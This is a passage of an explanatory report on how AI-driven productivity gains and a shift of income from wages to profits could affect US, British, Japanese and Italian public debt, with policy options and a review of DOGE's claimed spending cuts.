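| Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 1 point | 6% | 94 points | 81% |

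Greater inequality by itself helps the federal budget. The average household pays 20.6% of its income in federal taxes, while households in the top fifth pay 25.9%, so revenue rises more when extra income goes to the top. Dynan and colleagues find that this gain outweighs the losses from more pay exceeding the maximum subject to Social Security tax and fewer people earning enough to leave Medicaid.

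Job losses barely change the debt in the table, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output, perhaps by working longer hours. If they did not, GDP would be smaller and the debt would fall by less. The job losses would leave about 3 million people out of work at any given time, compared with the 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007.

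In the most extreme scenario, capital takes all the gains. GDP is 35% larger after three decades, but people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. Debt falls by 49 points, compared with 94 when labor shares the gains. The whole 45-point difference comes from assuming that the government collects 15% of the new capital income instead of 25.9%.

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's estimates of the tax on new investments that earn just enough to attract investors. The rate is around 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings other than housing, and they use 10% as a rough average. AI will also bring in profits above that minimum, and income from assets companies already own, and the government taxes both more heavily. The company pays 21%. Shareholders then pay about 9% of what is left, a low rate because they can delay the tax for years or avoid it by leaving the shares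 to their heirs:

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.28

If half of AI's capital income falls into each group, the average rate is 19%. Dynan and colleagues lower it to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

The equal split is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If all the income came from unusually high profits, the tax rate before evasion would be 28%, slightly above the 25.9% that the top fifth pay on all their income. If it all came from ordinary new investment, the rate would be 10%. The budget would therefore benefit more if a few AI companies earned enormous profits than if competition kept their profits low.

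### What a boom would bring in by 2030

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab made a shorter-term estimate in July. In their rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3%) higher than in CBO's baseline, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The scenario includes a shift of income from labor to capital. If labor's and capital's shares of income stayed at their 2026 levels, the gain would be about twice as large.

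In the scenario, GDP grows 3.3% a year, which would make the economy about 6% larger by 2030 than 1.8% growth would. Revenue would rise only about half as much as GDP in percentage terms. Axios reports that the $216 billion in added revenue is a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects that year. With slow AI growth, revenue would hardly change.

Growth of 3.3% a year would hold debt at 100% of GDP if the extra growth brought in about the usual revenue. If the shift to capital reduced revenue by $216 billion in 2030 and the loss kept growing at the same pace, debt in 2036 would be higher by 7% or 8% of GDP. By the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's rule of thumb, growth would have to be about half a point faster, or close to 3.8% a year, to make up for the loss.

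Researchers at RAND are more worried, because they expect AI to replace some of the people who pay the most tax. Wenger reports an estimate that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, software developers and financial professionals most affected. Dynan and colleagues assume instead that high earners gain the most. High earners pay a large share of federal taxes, so AI's effect on the budget depends on whether it raises their pay or replaces them.

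Tax revenue also depends on how much AI companies can charge. Monopoly prices would give them large profits for the government to tax, but if competition forces prices down to cost, the gain goes to customers as cheaper goods and brings in little tax. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, simulated AI displacing 10% of the workforce and found that higher corporate profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on pay unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly.

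### Is the labor share falling fast enough to matter?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, thinks these worries are overblown. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* uses a simple model that starts with a labor share of 57% and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion. A year of normal growth raises revenue to about $4.9 trillion, and the labor share would have to drop to roughly 52% that year to cancel the increase. To keep revenue below its starting level for a decade, the labor share would have to fall to about 21%. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

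The model's assumptions work against ITIF's own case, because it counts the tax lost on wages and leaves out the tax the government would collect on the profits that replaced them. But it tests only whether revenue falls in dollars, and a government whose costs rise every year can run short of money long before its revenue falls. The debt ratio depends on whether revenue keeps up with GDP.

Recent data show the labor share falling faster than ITIF's average. The share is at a record low, and over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose about 1.7 percentage points less than output per hour. That gap implies that the labor share fell by about 0.9 percentage points in one year, but the true fall may be smaller because BLS uses different price indexes for pay and output. A single year can also be misleading.

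That fall is far smaller than the five points a year in ITIF's model, but if it continued for ten years, about 9% of business output would move from workers to owners. At the tax rates Dynan and colleagues use, the government would lose up to 1% of GDP a year in revenue. That would make the budget gap, which Brookings estimates at 2.33% of GDP, noticeably harder to close.

The best evidence for ITIF's position is historical. The labor share of business output has slowly dropped by about 12 points since the early 1950s, yet federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP in six decades. Congress changed tax rates many times over that period, though, and pay at the top grew quickly, which helped keep revenue steady.

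The effects would be different if labor's share of income fell quickly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled an extreme case for Anthropic's research institute in which that share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP growth reaches 15% a year, so tax revenue would probably still rise in dollars, as ITIF predicts. The harder problem would be supporting the people without work.

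### Five ways AI could add to the deficit

The Brookings model in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) covers both revenue and spending. In it, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity cuts the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. That is nearly 5 points of GDP, or roughly $2.2 trillion, below the 6.7% deficit that CBO projects for that year.

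Harris and colleagues' starting point is very optimistic. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that even cutting the deficit to 3% of GDP would take growth of 4.4% a year, so they must be assuming either an enormous boom or a budget that responds more strongly to growth. They also find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than anything else in their model.

They then add five effects that could take back more than half of the gain:

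- **Longer lives.** Better medicine means more people collecting Social Security and Medicare. In a highly disruptive scenario, there are 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036.
- **Displaced workers.** About 6 million fewer people work, a drop similar to the one in the Covid-19 pandemic but probably permanent. They pay less tax, and more of them need food aid or disability benefits.
- **The shift to capital.** Income moves from wages to more lightly taxed profits.
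- **Higher interest rates.** These add around $60 billion to the government's interest costs.
- **Defense.** An arms race in AI adds over $350 billion to military spending over the decade.

The dollar figures Bove reports suggest that some of these matter much more than others. Defense costs about $35 billion a year on average. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the government spends about $42,400 a year on a typical retiree, so 3 million more retirees would cost about $130 billion a year. Defense, retirees and interest together come to about $225 billion a year, only a fifth of the $1.1 trillion or more that disappears. Most of the rest probably comes from having fewer workers and taxing their replacements more lightly.

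AI could add to the deficit by helping people live longer. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) estimates that AI's effect on the annual deficit in 2044 could range from an increase of 1% of GDP to a decrease of 1.5%. The deficit rises in cases where AI keeps people alive longer, or leads them to use more health care, without making that care cheaper.

If AI reduced misdiagnosis, public spending could fall or rise. Harris and colleagues cite research estimating that diagnostic errors kill 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable 424,000. If AI caught an error in time to prevent a disability, public health spending would probably fall, because people with disabilities have medical costs 2.5 times as high as other people's. If it saved the life of a 70-year-old, that person might collect benefits for another 15 years, which would increase government spending.

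The economists revised the paper in 2025 to cover only Social Security, Medicare and the related interest. Without the boost from faster economic growth, the range was worse at both ends. Medical advances alone could add as much as 1.63% of GDP to the deficit or reduce it by as much as 0.82%.

### Supporting displaced workers

In May, the Yale Budget Lab used forecasts from the survey by Karger and colleagues to test what would happen to the debt if productivity grew 2.5% a year.

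| Scenario | Debt in 2035, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI boom | 118% |
| Faster productivity growth, full employment | 100% |
| Faster productivity growth, fewer people working, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108% |
| The same, with about $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112% |

The smaller payment matches current unemployment benefits, and the larger one matches what the government spends on a retiree. Most of the rise in debt from 100% to 108% of GDP comes from the loss of displaced workers' output and the taxes on their wages. Raising support by about $37,000 per worker adds 4 points to the debt, so the first $5,500 accounts for only about 0.6 points of the rise, and the lost output and taxes account for the other 7 or so. Even if the government gave these workers nothing, debt would still reach about 107% of GDP. Angelo, however, takes the results to mean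 that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if Washington gave them no extra support.

Third Way reports the same study's results in terms of the deficit. Faster productivity growth lowers the deficit by 1.63% of GDP in 2035, but by only 0.78% once the model includes a smaller workforce and some support for displaced workers. Axios reports a larger drop of 2.5 points at full employment, from 6.2% to 3.7% of GDP. Third Way's smaller figure may leave out interest, since 18 points less debt would save the government about 0.8% of GDP a year in interest.

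Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Axios that looking at productivity alone can give "an overly rosy view". Still, debt is lower in every scenario with faster productivity growth than it would be without a boom.

### Higher taxes on capital

The most direct remedy is to tax capital more. The law professor Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, would work within the existing system by returning the top income tax rate to its level before the 2017 tax cuts, raising the corporate rate and ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on inherited gains. Others want to tax wealth. A California proposal would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years, but it's unclear whether the Constitution would allow a federal version.

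The main objection is that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and slow the growth the budget depends on. ITIF warns that companies would spend less on AI infrastructure and research, and investors can also move their money abroad. In the scenarios by Dynan and colleagues where AI adds one percentage point to TFP growth, raising the tax on the new capital income from 15% to 25.9% would lower debt by 94 points instead of 49. The benefit of the tax increase would disappear only if it also eliminated half of the extra growth, which would be a very large effect. The calculation assumes, however, that the government could collect the higher rate.

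A well-designed tax could do less harm. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, from any return above it, which economists call rent. Suppose investors will build a data center if it earns 8% a year, and it earns 20% because its owner has few competitors. The government could tax the extra 12 percentage points heavily and the data center would still be built, but a heavy tax on the first 8 might stop the project. In practice, it is hard to tell how much of a company's profit is rent.

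Some proposals would tax AI directly, for example by taxing the computing power it uses. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the tax base is too small. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year. Cato argues that taking all of it would not cover the federal deficit, and that companies would move their AI work overseas long before the tax got that high. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) doesn't endorse any single AI tax. ITEP favors more progressive taxation, and its options include stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

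Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption, since taxes on labor can raise little if labor's share of income becomes very small. Owners of capital would pay when they spend their gains. A consumption tax falls hardest on poorer households, who spend most of what they earn, unless it exempts a basic amount of spending. The tax would also miss profits that nobody spends. A Brookings article describes a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn, leaving little taxable profit.

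The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes, sees no evidence yet of massive disruption from AI and wants only reforms that would make sense however AI develops. Existing taxes already raise some revenue from the AI boom. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered taxes on its residents in 2025 partly because data centers pay so much property tax, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

### Wage insurance and other support

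Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay. Until 2022, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade offered it to people aged 50 and over. It covered half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $4,000 a year. Studies of the program found that it raised employment and earnings in the short run but did not noticeably change earnings in the long run.

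The main objection to wage insurance is that the government can rarely tell whether AI caused a particular layoff. If only workers displaced by AI qualified, officials would have to make that judgment millions of times, and people who lost their jobs for other reasons would get nothing. If everyone who lost a job qualified, the program would cost much more. Wage insurance also does nothing for people who never find another job, which is the worry in the most extreme scenarios.

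Unemployment insurance is easier to expand because it already exists and doesn't depend on why someone lost a job. But it usually replaces only about half of a worker's pay for 26 weeks. That may be too short to learn a new occupation, and longer benefits weaken the incentive to look for work. The economist Robert Litan proposes an alternative and estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

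If large numbers of jobs disappeared for good, Congress might consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year per person would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the government spends on everything except defense and interest, so it would far exceed any budget gain from AI.

### A public stake in companies

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. If such a fund held shares in American companies, the public would receive part of the profits from AI directly and depend less on the tax code. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits, but they have strong reasons to raise payments to their shareholders. A future Congress would also find it harder to sell off the fund than to cut a tax rate.

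The main problem for a government already deep in debt is how to pay for the shares. If it borrows $1 trillion at 5% and the shares return 7% a year, the fund earns $20 billion a year after interest. But if share prices then fall 30%, the government still owes $1 trillion and holds shares worth $700 billion. Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet and warn that Congress might spend money that never arrived if budget forecasts counted the expected returns without allowing for the risk.

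The government could avoid borrowing by requiring AI companies to hand over some of their shares as a one-time tax. It would then have to decide which companies count as AI companies, or how much of a company's profit comes from AI. It would also have to decide whether to vote its shares. Some policymakers would want the fund to promote social goals, while others fear that officials would favor their friends or interfere in business decisions.

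## The same question in Europe, Britain and Japan

An AI boom could leave government debt in rich countries about 10 points of GDP lower in 2036 than it would otherwise be, according to an early estimate from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. That would offset a quarter of the increase the OECD expects by then. OECD research suggests that Britain could gain about as much productivity from AI as the United States, while Italy and Japan might gain only half as much. Much of the profit may also go to American companies, where other countries can't tax it.

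### What AI could do to debt by 2036

The OECD expects debt across its member countries to rise from 110% of output to roughly 150% in 2036. If AI raised both productivity and employment, debt would reach about 140% instead, according to an estimate that Filiz Unsal, who helps run the OECD's economic research, gave in Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (February 2026). On a straight line from 110% to 150%, debt passes 140% in the middle of 2033, so the boom would delay reaching that level by about two and a half years.

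The estimate depends on AI creating more jobs than it destroys. But Unsal also said that wages are more likely to rise if AI doesn't increase employment. Governments might therefore get more taxpayers or better-paid ones, but they can't count on both.

Reuters also asked three economists about the United States. Kevin Khang of the asset manager Vanguard thinks AI will most likely lift growth to an average of 3% through 2040, with debt at around 120% of GDP in the late 2030s. If AI disappoints and investors demand higher interest rates, he expects debt of 180%. He said AI is "just buying us the time" to repair the budget. A second economist puts debt at roughly 120% in the best case. The third, Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects hardly any change within a decade.

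CBO already projects debt of 120% of GDP in 2036 without a boom, so the two more hopeful economists probably start from a worse budget outlook than CBO does. Timing is another worry. The rating agency S&P assumes AI will have no major effect on public finances before 2030. Christian Keller of Barclays warned that a recession could make investors nervous about the debt before any boom arrives.

### How a small change in the forecast moves the British budget

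The British government's plans depend heavily on a productivity forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts, and the government tests its budget against them. The government's main budget rule is that revenue must cover day-to-day spending, which excludes investment, by the 2029–30 financial year.

The OBR's productivity forecasts have usually been too high. Its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* reports that over ten years it lowered its assumption for medium-term growth from around 2.2% a year to 1.25%. In November 2025 it cut the assumption again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), that change alone could have lowered revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. The government had been on course to meet its fiscal rule by only £10 billion.

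The revenue forecast rose by £16 billion anyway, before any new policies, because the OBR also expected higher inflation and wages. British governments collect about 40% of labor income in tax but only 17% of corporate profits, so a shift toward wages brings in money even when the economy grows more slowly. Frozen income tax thresholds also raised revenue. But forecast spending rose by £22 billion, and the margin shrank to £4 billion. The government then raised taxes by £26 billion and ended with a margin of £22 billion.

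The table shows how sensitive British borrowing is to growth and interest rates. The last three rows come from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October.

| Change in the forecast | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth 0.3 points lower | About £16 billion less revenue in 2029–30 |
| Productivity growth 0.5 points lower | Borrowing £40 billion higher by 2030–31 |
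| Productivity growth 0.5 points higher | Borrowing £50 billion lower by 2030–31 |
| Interest rates one point higher | Borrowing about £16 billion higher in the medium term |

The OBR expects the government to borrow £67 billion in 2030–31, so half a point of extra productivity growth would remove about three-quarters of it. That is a much larger effect, relative to the deficit, than in the United States. One reason is that British government revenue is about 41% of GDP, while US federal revenue is about 17%, so each extra pound of output brings in more tax. (American states and cities also collect taxes, but those don't pay the federal debt.)

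### What the OBR expects from AI

The OBR's forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the end of the five-year forecast period, twice what CBO expects for the United States. The OBR first published that figure in November 2025 and kept it in October 2026. Judging by the table, borrowing in 2030–31 might be about £16 billion higher if AI added nothing. The government's margin for meeting its fiscal rule in 2029–30 is now only £15 billion.

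The OBR has considered effects on productivity growth ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that most of the gain is likely to come in the second half of the next ten years, too late for the current government. The OBR thinks AI will probably add less to productivity over the first five years than computers and the internet did before 2008.

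British firms don't seem to be adopting AI more slowly than American ones. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses said they used at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. The US figure is about 25%, but the two surveys ask different questions. The OBR also looked for signs of AI in output per worker.

| Industry | Growth a year, 2016 to 2019 | Growth a year, late 2024 to mid-2026 |
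|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Health and social work | −1.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The first two rows fit an AI boom, since those industries make and use a lot of AI. But hotels and restaurants, which probably use far less, sped up by about as much as information and communication. Growth nearly stopped in finance, where American executives expected some of their largest gains. As in the United States, the industry figures do not show that AI caused the pickup.

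Britain's longer-run productivity record is much weaker than the American one. Output per hour grew 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, but only 0.6% a year in the 2010s and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. In the United States, output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, though that figure leaves out government and nonprofit work.

British statisticians have since changed how they count hours, mainly by assuming that people take all their annual leave. On the new method, output per hour grew 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2024 instead of 0.4%. The change doesn't give the government any more money, because the same workers are now estimated to have produced almost the same output in fewer hours. Output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, grew 0.7% a year instead of 0.6%.

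### Why faster growth may not shrink British debt for long

The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) covers the next 50 years. In one scenario, TFP grows 1.3% a year instead of 1.0%, and a larger effect from AI is one possible reason. Debt then starts to rise unsustainably nearly 20 years later than in the main scenario, and in 2075–76 it is about 120 percentage points of GDP lower.

That result assumes that governments don't spend the extra revenue. If non-interest spending stays constant as a share of GDP, as it broadly has for the past 50 years, debt is only slightly lower than in the main scenario. Dynan and colleagues raised the same objection to the American projections.

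Pensions make it harder to restrain spending in Britain than in the United States. American retirees' payments rise only with prices, but Britain's "triple lock" raised the state pension each year by the growth in earnings, inflation or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Pensions therefore rose at least as fast as earnings, and faster whenever earnings growth fell below inflation or 2.5%. Under this rule, the OBR projected that the state pension would cost about 9% of GDP in 2075–76, up from 5% in 2030–31. Raising it only with average earnings would hold the cost to about 7%.

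The government has since announced a reform that stops pensions from permanently keeping those gains on wages. This saves money whether or not AI raises growth, but the government also plans to spend more on care for elderly and disabled people.

British law links most income tax thresholds to prices by default, so when wages grow faster than prices, more income is taxed at higher rates. The OBR estimates that keeping to this rule for 50 years would raise revenue by 6% of GDP, before allowing for people who would work less. But by the late 2060s, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would be paying the 40% rate that now applies to higher earners. The OBR considers this such a large change that its main scenario raises thresholds with earnings instead. Faster wage growth from AI would bring minimum-wage workers into the 40% band sooner.

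AI might help more by making health care cheaper to provide. In the main scenario, health spending rises from 8% to 13% of GDP over the period, partly because productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than at other employers. Without that cost pressure, health spending would reach only about 9%. Treating more patients with the same hospital staff could therefore help the budget more than an equally large productivity gain at a software company, provided the government kept the savings.

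### When the profits go abroad

AI could also shift income from workers to companies, as it might in the United States. Wages and salaries are now about 40% of British GDP. The OBR tested a deliberately extreme case in which they fall to 20% by 2075–76 and profits take their place. In this analysis, the average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, which is higher than the 17% above because it includes capital gains tax. Moving 20% of GDP from one to the other costs the government nearly 4% of GDP a year:

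20% × (46% − 27%) = 3.8%

This hasn't started to happen in Britain, where labor's share of income, which includes more than wages and salaries, has stayed at around 55% since the mid-1980s. The American share has fallen to a record low.

The loss could be larger if a foreign company supplies the AI. Suppose a design studio in London uses an AI system to replace a designer who costs £40,000 a year. At the rates above, the government was collecting about £18,400 in tax on the designer's pay. If a British company supplied the system, all £40,000 would become British profit, and the government would collect about £10,800 in tax on it.

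Suppose the studio pays an American company £10,000 a year for the system and keeps the other £30,000 as profit. Britain collects about £8,100, and other governments probably collect most of the tax on the American company's profit. At that price, Britain loses more tax from wages being replaced by profits than from money going abroad. But if the American company has few competitors and charges £30,000, British tax falls to £2,700.

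The designer may find another job and start paying tax again, and British shareholders may own part of the American company. Still, the United States would collect more of the tax on AI profits than a country that mostly buys AI from abroad.

### Italy, Japan and the cost of aging

The OECD study *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) applies Acemoglu's task-based method industry by industry, assuming slow, medium or fast adoption. According to Reuters, OECD research puts productivity gains in Italy and Japan at half those in the United States because their firms adopt AI more slowly and the industries that could benefit most are smaller.

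An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to growth in output per hour. Halving that range gives a rough estimate of 0.2 to 0.45 points for Italy and Japan. The German executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a similar gain of about 0.3 points a year.

Much of that gain may only make up for a shrinking workforce. If hours worked fall 0.5% a year and output per hour rises 1%, GDP grows about 0.5% a year. If AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, GDP growth reaches about 0.8%, which is still slow for a country with heavy debts.

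Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, and its total GDP has grown slowly. But research by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, which the OBR cites, found that output per working-age adult held up relatively well. Workers kept becoming more productive, but there were fewer of them, and the debt ratio depends on total output.

Britain has aged more slowly than most large rich countries because many working-age immigrants arrived. But net migration fell from 331,000 in 2024 to 171,000 in 2025, and official projections show deaths exceeding births from this year. The OBR simulated today's economy with the population structure it expects in 2075. In the simulation, people worked nearly 8% fewer hours on average and GDP per person was 5% lower, even though each worker had more equipment and earned more per hour.

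Even a small AI gain could be valuable to Japan because its gross government debt is about twice its GDP, while American debt is about equal to GDP. If AI added 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in the United States and 0.3 points in Japan, and interest rates stayed the same, the extra growth would reduce existing debt relative to GDP by about 0.6 points a year in both countries.

But interest rates might not stay the same. The OBR warns that countries that dominate AI infrastructure could draw capital away from others and raise those countries' borrowing costs. If an American boom raised interest rates by half a point in both the United States and Japan, existing American debt would still shrink by about 0.1 points a year once the government had refinanced its old bonds. Japan's would grow by about 0.4 points a year, because interest rates there would have risen by more than growth.

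## Cutting government waste

If US agencies permanently halved their overpayments, federal debt in 2036 would be about 2.5 percentage points of GDP lower than projected, compared with the rise of about 20 points that CBO expects by then. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) claimed $215 billion in savings before it closed in July 2026, but auditors could not work out how it had calculated most of the savings they examined, and federal spending kept rising.

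### What counts as waste

Politicians use the word "waste" for payments sent to the wrong person, for fraud such as fake clinics, and for programs they dislike, such as foreign aid, that may be working as Congress intended. The table compares the official estimates with the 2026 deficit. All shares of GDP use 2026 output, about $32 trillion.

| Problem | Latest official estimate | Share of GDP | Share of the 2026 deficit |
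|---|---|---|---|
| Improper payments | $186 billion in 2025, of which $153 billion was overpayments | 0.6% | 9% |
| Fraud | $233 billion to $521 billion a year, from 2018–2022 data | 0.7% to 1.6% | 12% to 26% |
| Duplicated programs and inefficient operations | $132 billion to $251 billion in total | Under 0.1% a year, if spread over ten years | About 1% |
| Uncollected taxes | $606 billion for 2022 | 1.9% | 30% |
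| Programs that critics oppose | None | | |
| The deficit itself | $1.99 trillion in 2026 | 6.2% | 100% |

The figures for improper payments come from *Improper Payments*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Fixing every improper payment would save less than the $186 billion total, because about $10 billion was underpayments and about $23 billion more involved missing paperwork or broken procedures. Nearly three-quarters of the total came from five program areas, led by Medicare ($57 billion) and Medicaid ($37 billion). One of the five was a pandemic grant program for theaters and other venues, whose $10 billion in improper payments won't recur.

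Fraud is deliberate, and much of it is never recorded as an improper payment because nobody notices it. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) therefore based its estimate partly on investigators' data, such as the number of cases they sent for prosecution. The range is wide because the risk of fraud varied from year to year, so the upper end probably describes the pandemic, when agencies paid out emergency money quickly. The estimate overlaps with improper payments, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

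GAO's estimates cover duplication and inefficiency together. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 610 unfinished recommendations for reducing them, and GAO (2026) estimates that carrying out all its open recommendations would save $132 billion to $251 billion. The largest saving, $156.9 billion over ten years, could come from making Medicare pay the same price for an office visit wherever the patient sees the doctor. This would also cut the income of providers that now receive the higher price. Such changes are slow, but Congress and agencies have gained about $774 billion from them since 2011, or roughly $50 billion a year.

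Uncollected taxes cost more than any other item in the table. The IRS (2024), the federal tax agency, projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, and that late payments and enforcement would recover only $90 billion of it. Most of the gap comes from people who file on time but report too little. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy because employers report them too. Where the IRS receives little or no outside information, as with some rental and farm income, taxpayers misreport about 55% of it. The 2022 figure is the latest because the IRS has delayed its next update.

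Nobody can officially estimate the last kind of waste, because it depends on what people want the government to do. Ending a program saves money, but the public loses what the program provided.

### What the government spends its money on

Federal spending was about 22.9% of GDP in fiscal year 2026, or roughly $7.4 trillion. Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion and Medicare almost $1.1 trillion (Harring, 2026, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*). Net interest cost more than $1 trillion, and these three items together took over half the budget. Defense costs a little less than interest, and GAO's figures imply that Medicaid costs around $600 billion a year. Adding those two brings the share to about 70%.

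Interest is a legal obligation, and benefits follow formulas in law. Better checks can stop incorrect benefit payments, but most of the money goes to people who qualify for it. If a government leaves benefits alone, its savings from cutting waste have to come from the remaining 30% of the budget, or from defense.

### How DOGE's target shrank

Musk first promised to cut $2 trillion, more than all the spending Congress sets each year, which was just under $1.9 trillion in 2025, including defense. He soon halved the target to $1 trillion and later reduced it to $150 billion, Quartz reported.

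President Trump created DOGE in January 2025, and Musk left at the end of May. DOGE listed canceled contracts, grants and leases on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. Its staff updated the page about every two weeks at first, then less often, and for the last time on January 1, 2026. On July 4, 2026, DOGE announced that its formal mission was over. By then it claimed $215 billion in savings, including $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases.

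GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined that $110 billion. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, so the auditors compared the list with government databases.

| | Number listed | Savings DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61 billion | Agencies had not terminated contracts that accounted for $27.4 billion |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49 billion | No way to verify the method behind 96% of the savings |
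| Leases | 264 | $113 million | About $32 million in savings, before moving costs |

### Why a canceled contract may save nothing

Suppose an agency signs a contract with a design studio for up to $1 million of brochures over five years and has ordered $400,000 worth so far. It has not promised to order the rest. If the agency cancels the contract, DOGE's published method counts the other $600,000 as savings. The actual savings could be smaller, because the agency may never have planned to order the rest, may owe the studio for work in progress, or may hire another studio to finish the job.

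GAO found examples of each problem. The Air Force lowered the ceiling on a $12.5 billion computer contract by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings. The contract is still running, and an official told GAO that the Air Force could raise the ceiling again. In another case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract to modernize a defense agency's financial management, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to finish the work. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at military hospitals, although it had agreed to leave that contract alone.

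An agency saves money more reliably when it takes back funds it has already set aside for a contract. Across 21 defense and health contracts that GAO studied closely, agencies took back $77.8 million. DOGE had claimed more than $5.7 billion in savings from just two of those contracts. Agencies may still spend the recovered money on something else unless Congress cancels the funding, as it did in July 2025 with about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid.

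DOGE's total also combines savings over very different periods. The Air Force contract runs for ten years, so even a genuine $4 billion saving would be about $400 million a year. A smaller workforce, by contrast, saves money every year. The Cato Institute found that federal employment fell by about 9% in 2025. Civilian pay and benefits are only around 5% of the budget, so a lasting cut of that size would save roughly $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. That may be DOGE's most durable saving, if agencies don't rehire the staff or pay contractors to replace them.

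### Spending kept rising

Federal spending rose by $376 billion, or 6%, in the first 11 months of fiscal 2025 compared with the same period a year earlier, according to Quartz, though fiscal 2025 began before DOGE existed. Full-year spending would have been $131 billion higher without a one-time accounting change to student loans (The Fiscal Times, 2025). In the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, spending rose another 4% after adjusting for the calendar, according to *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Fiscal Times, 2026).

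The US began fiscal 2027 with a $404 billion deficit in October, a record for that month. Lawder attributes part of the increase in spending to farm relief, the military and interest (*US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, 2026).

DOGE may have saved money even though total federal spending rose. Social Security, Medicare and interest together grew by more than $200 billion in fiscal 2026, enough to outweigh large savings elsewhere. But the rise in total spending shows that cuts on this scale cannot offset the growth of those three items for long.

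### What the cuts cost

Musk acknowledged that DOGE had "accidently let go" some workers, including people doing important regulatory work, and the government had to restore their jobs (Fortune). Some lease cancellations also backfired. In one case, the building's owner refused to reverse the cancellation, and the government had to sign a new lease costing over $1.5 million more a year.

Bastion Daily, a little-known news site, cites a CBS News analysis that estimated the costs of DOGE's work at $135 billion or more, when DOGE was claiming $160 billion in savings. The site also mentions up to $198 billion in lost tax revenue. These figures are far less certain than GAO's findings, and some of the costs, such as lost working time, would not appear directly in the budget.

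Losing tax collectors is probably the most expensive mistake in the long run. The IRS's advisory council warned that staff and budget cuts could keep the tax gap near $700 billion, according to CFO Dive. The IRS estimates that it would collect about $46 billion more a year if the share of taxes paid voluntarily and on time rose by one percentage point. That is more than DOGE is likely to save from a smaller workforce.

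### The case for DOGE

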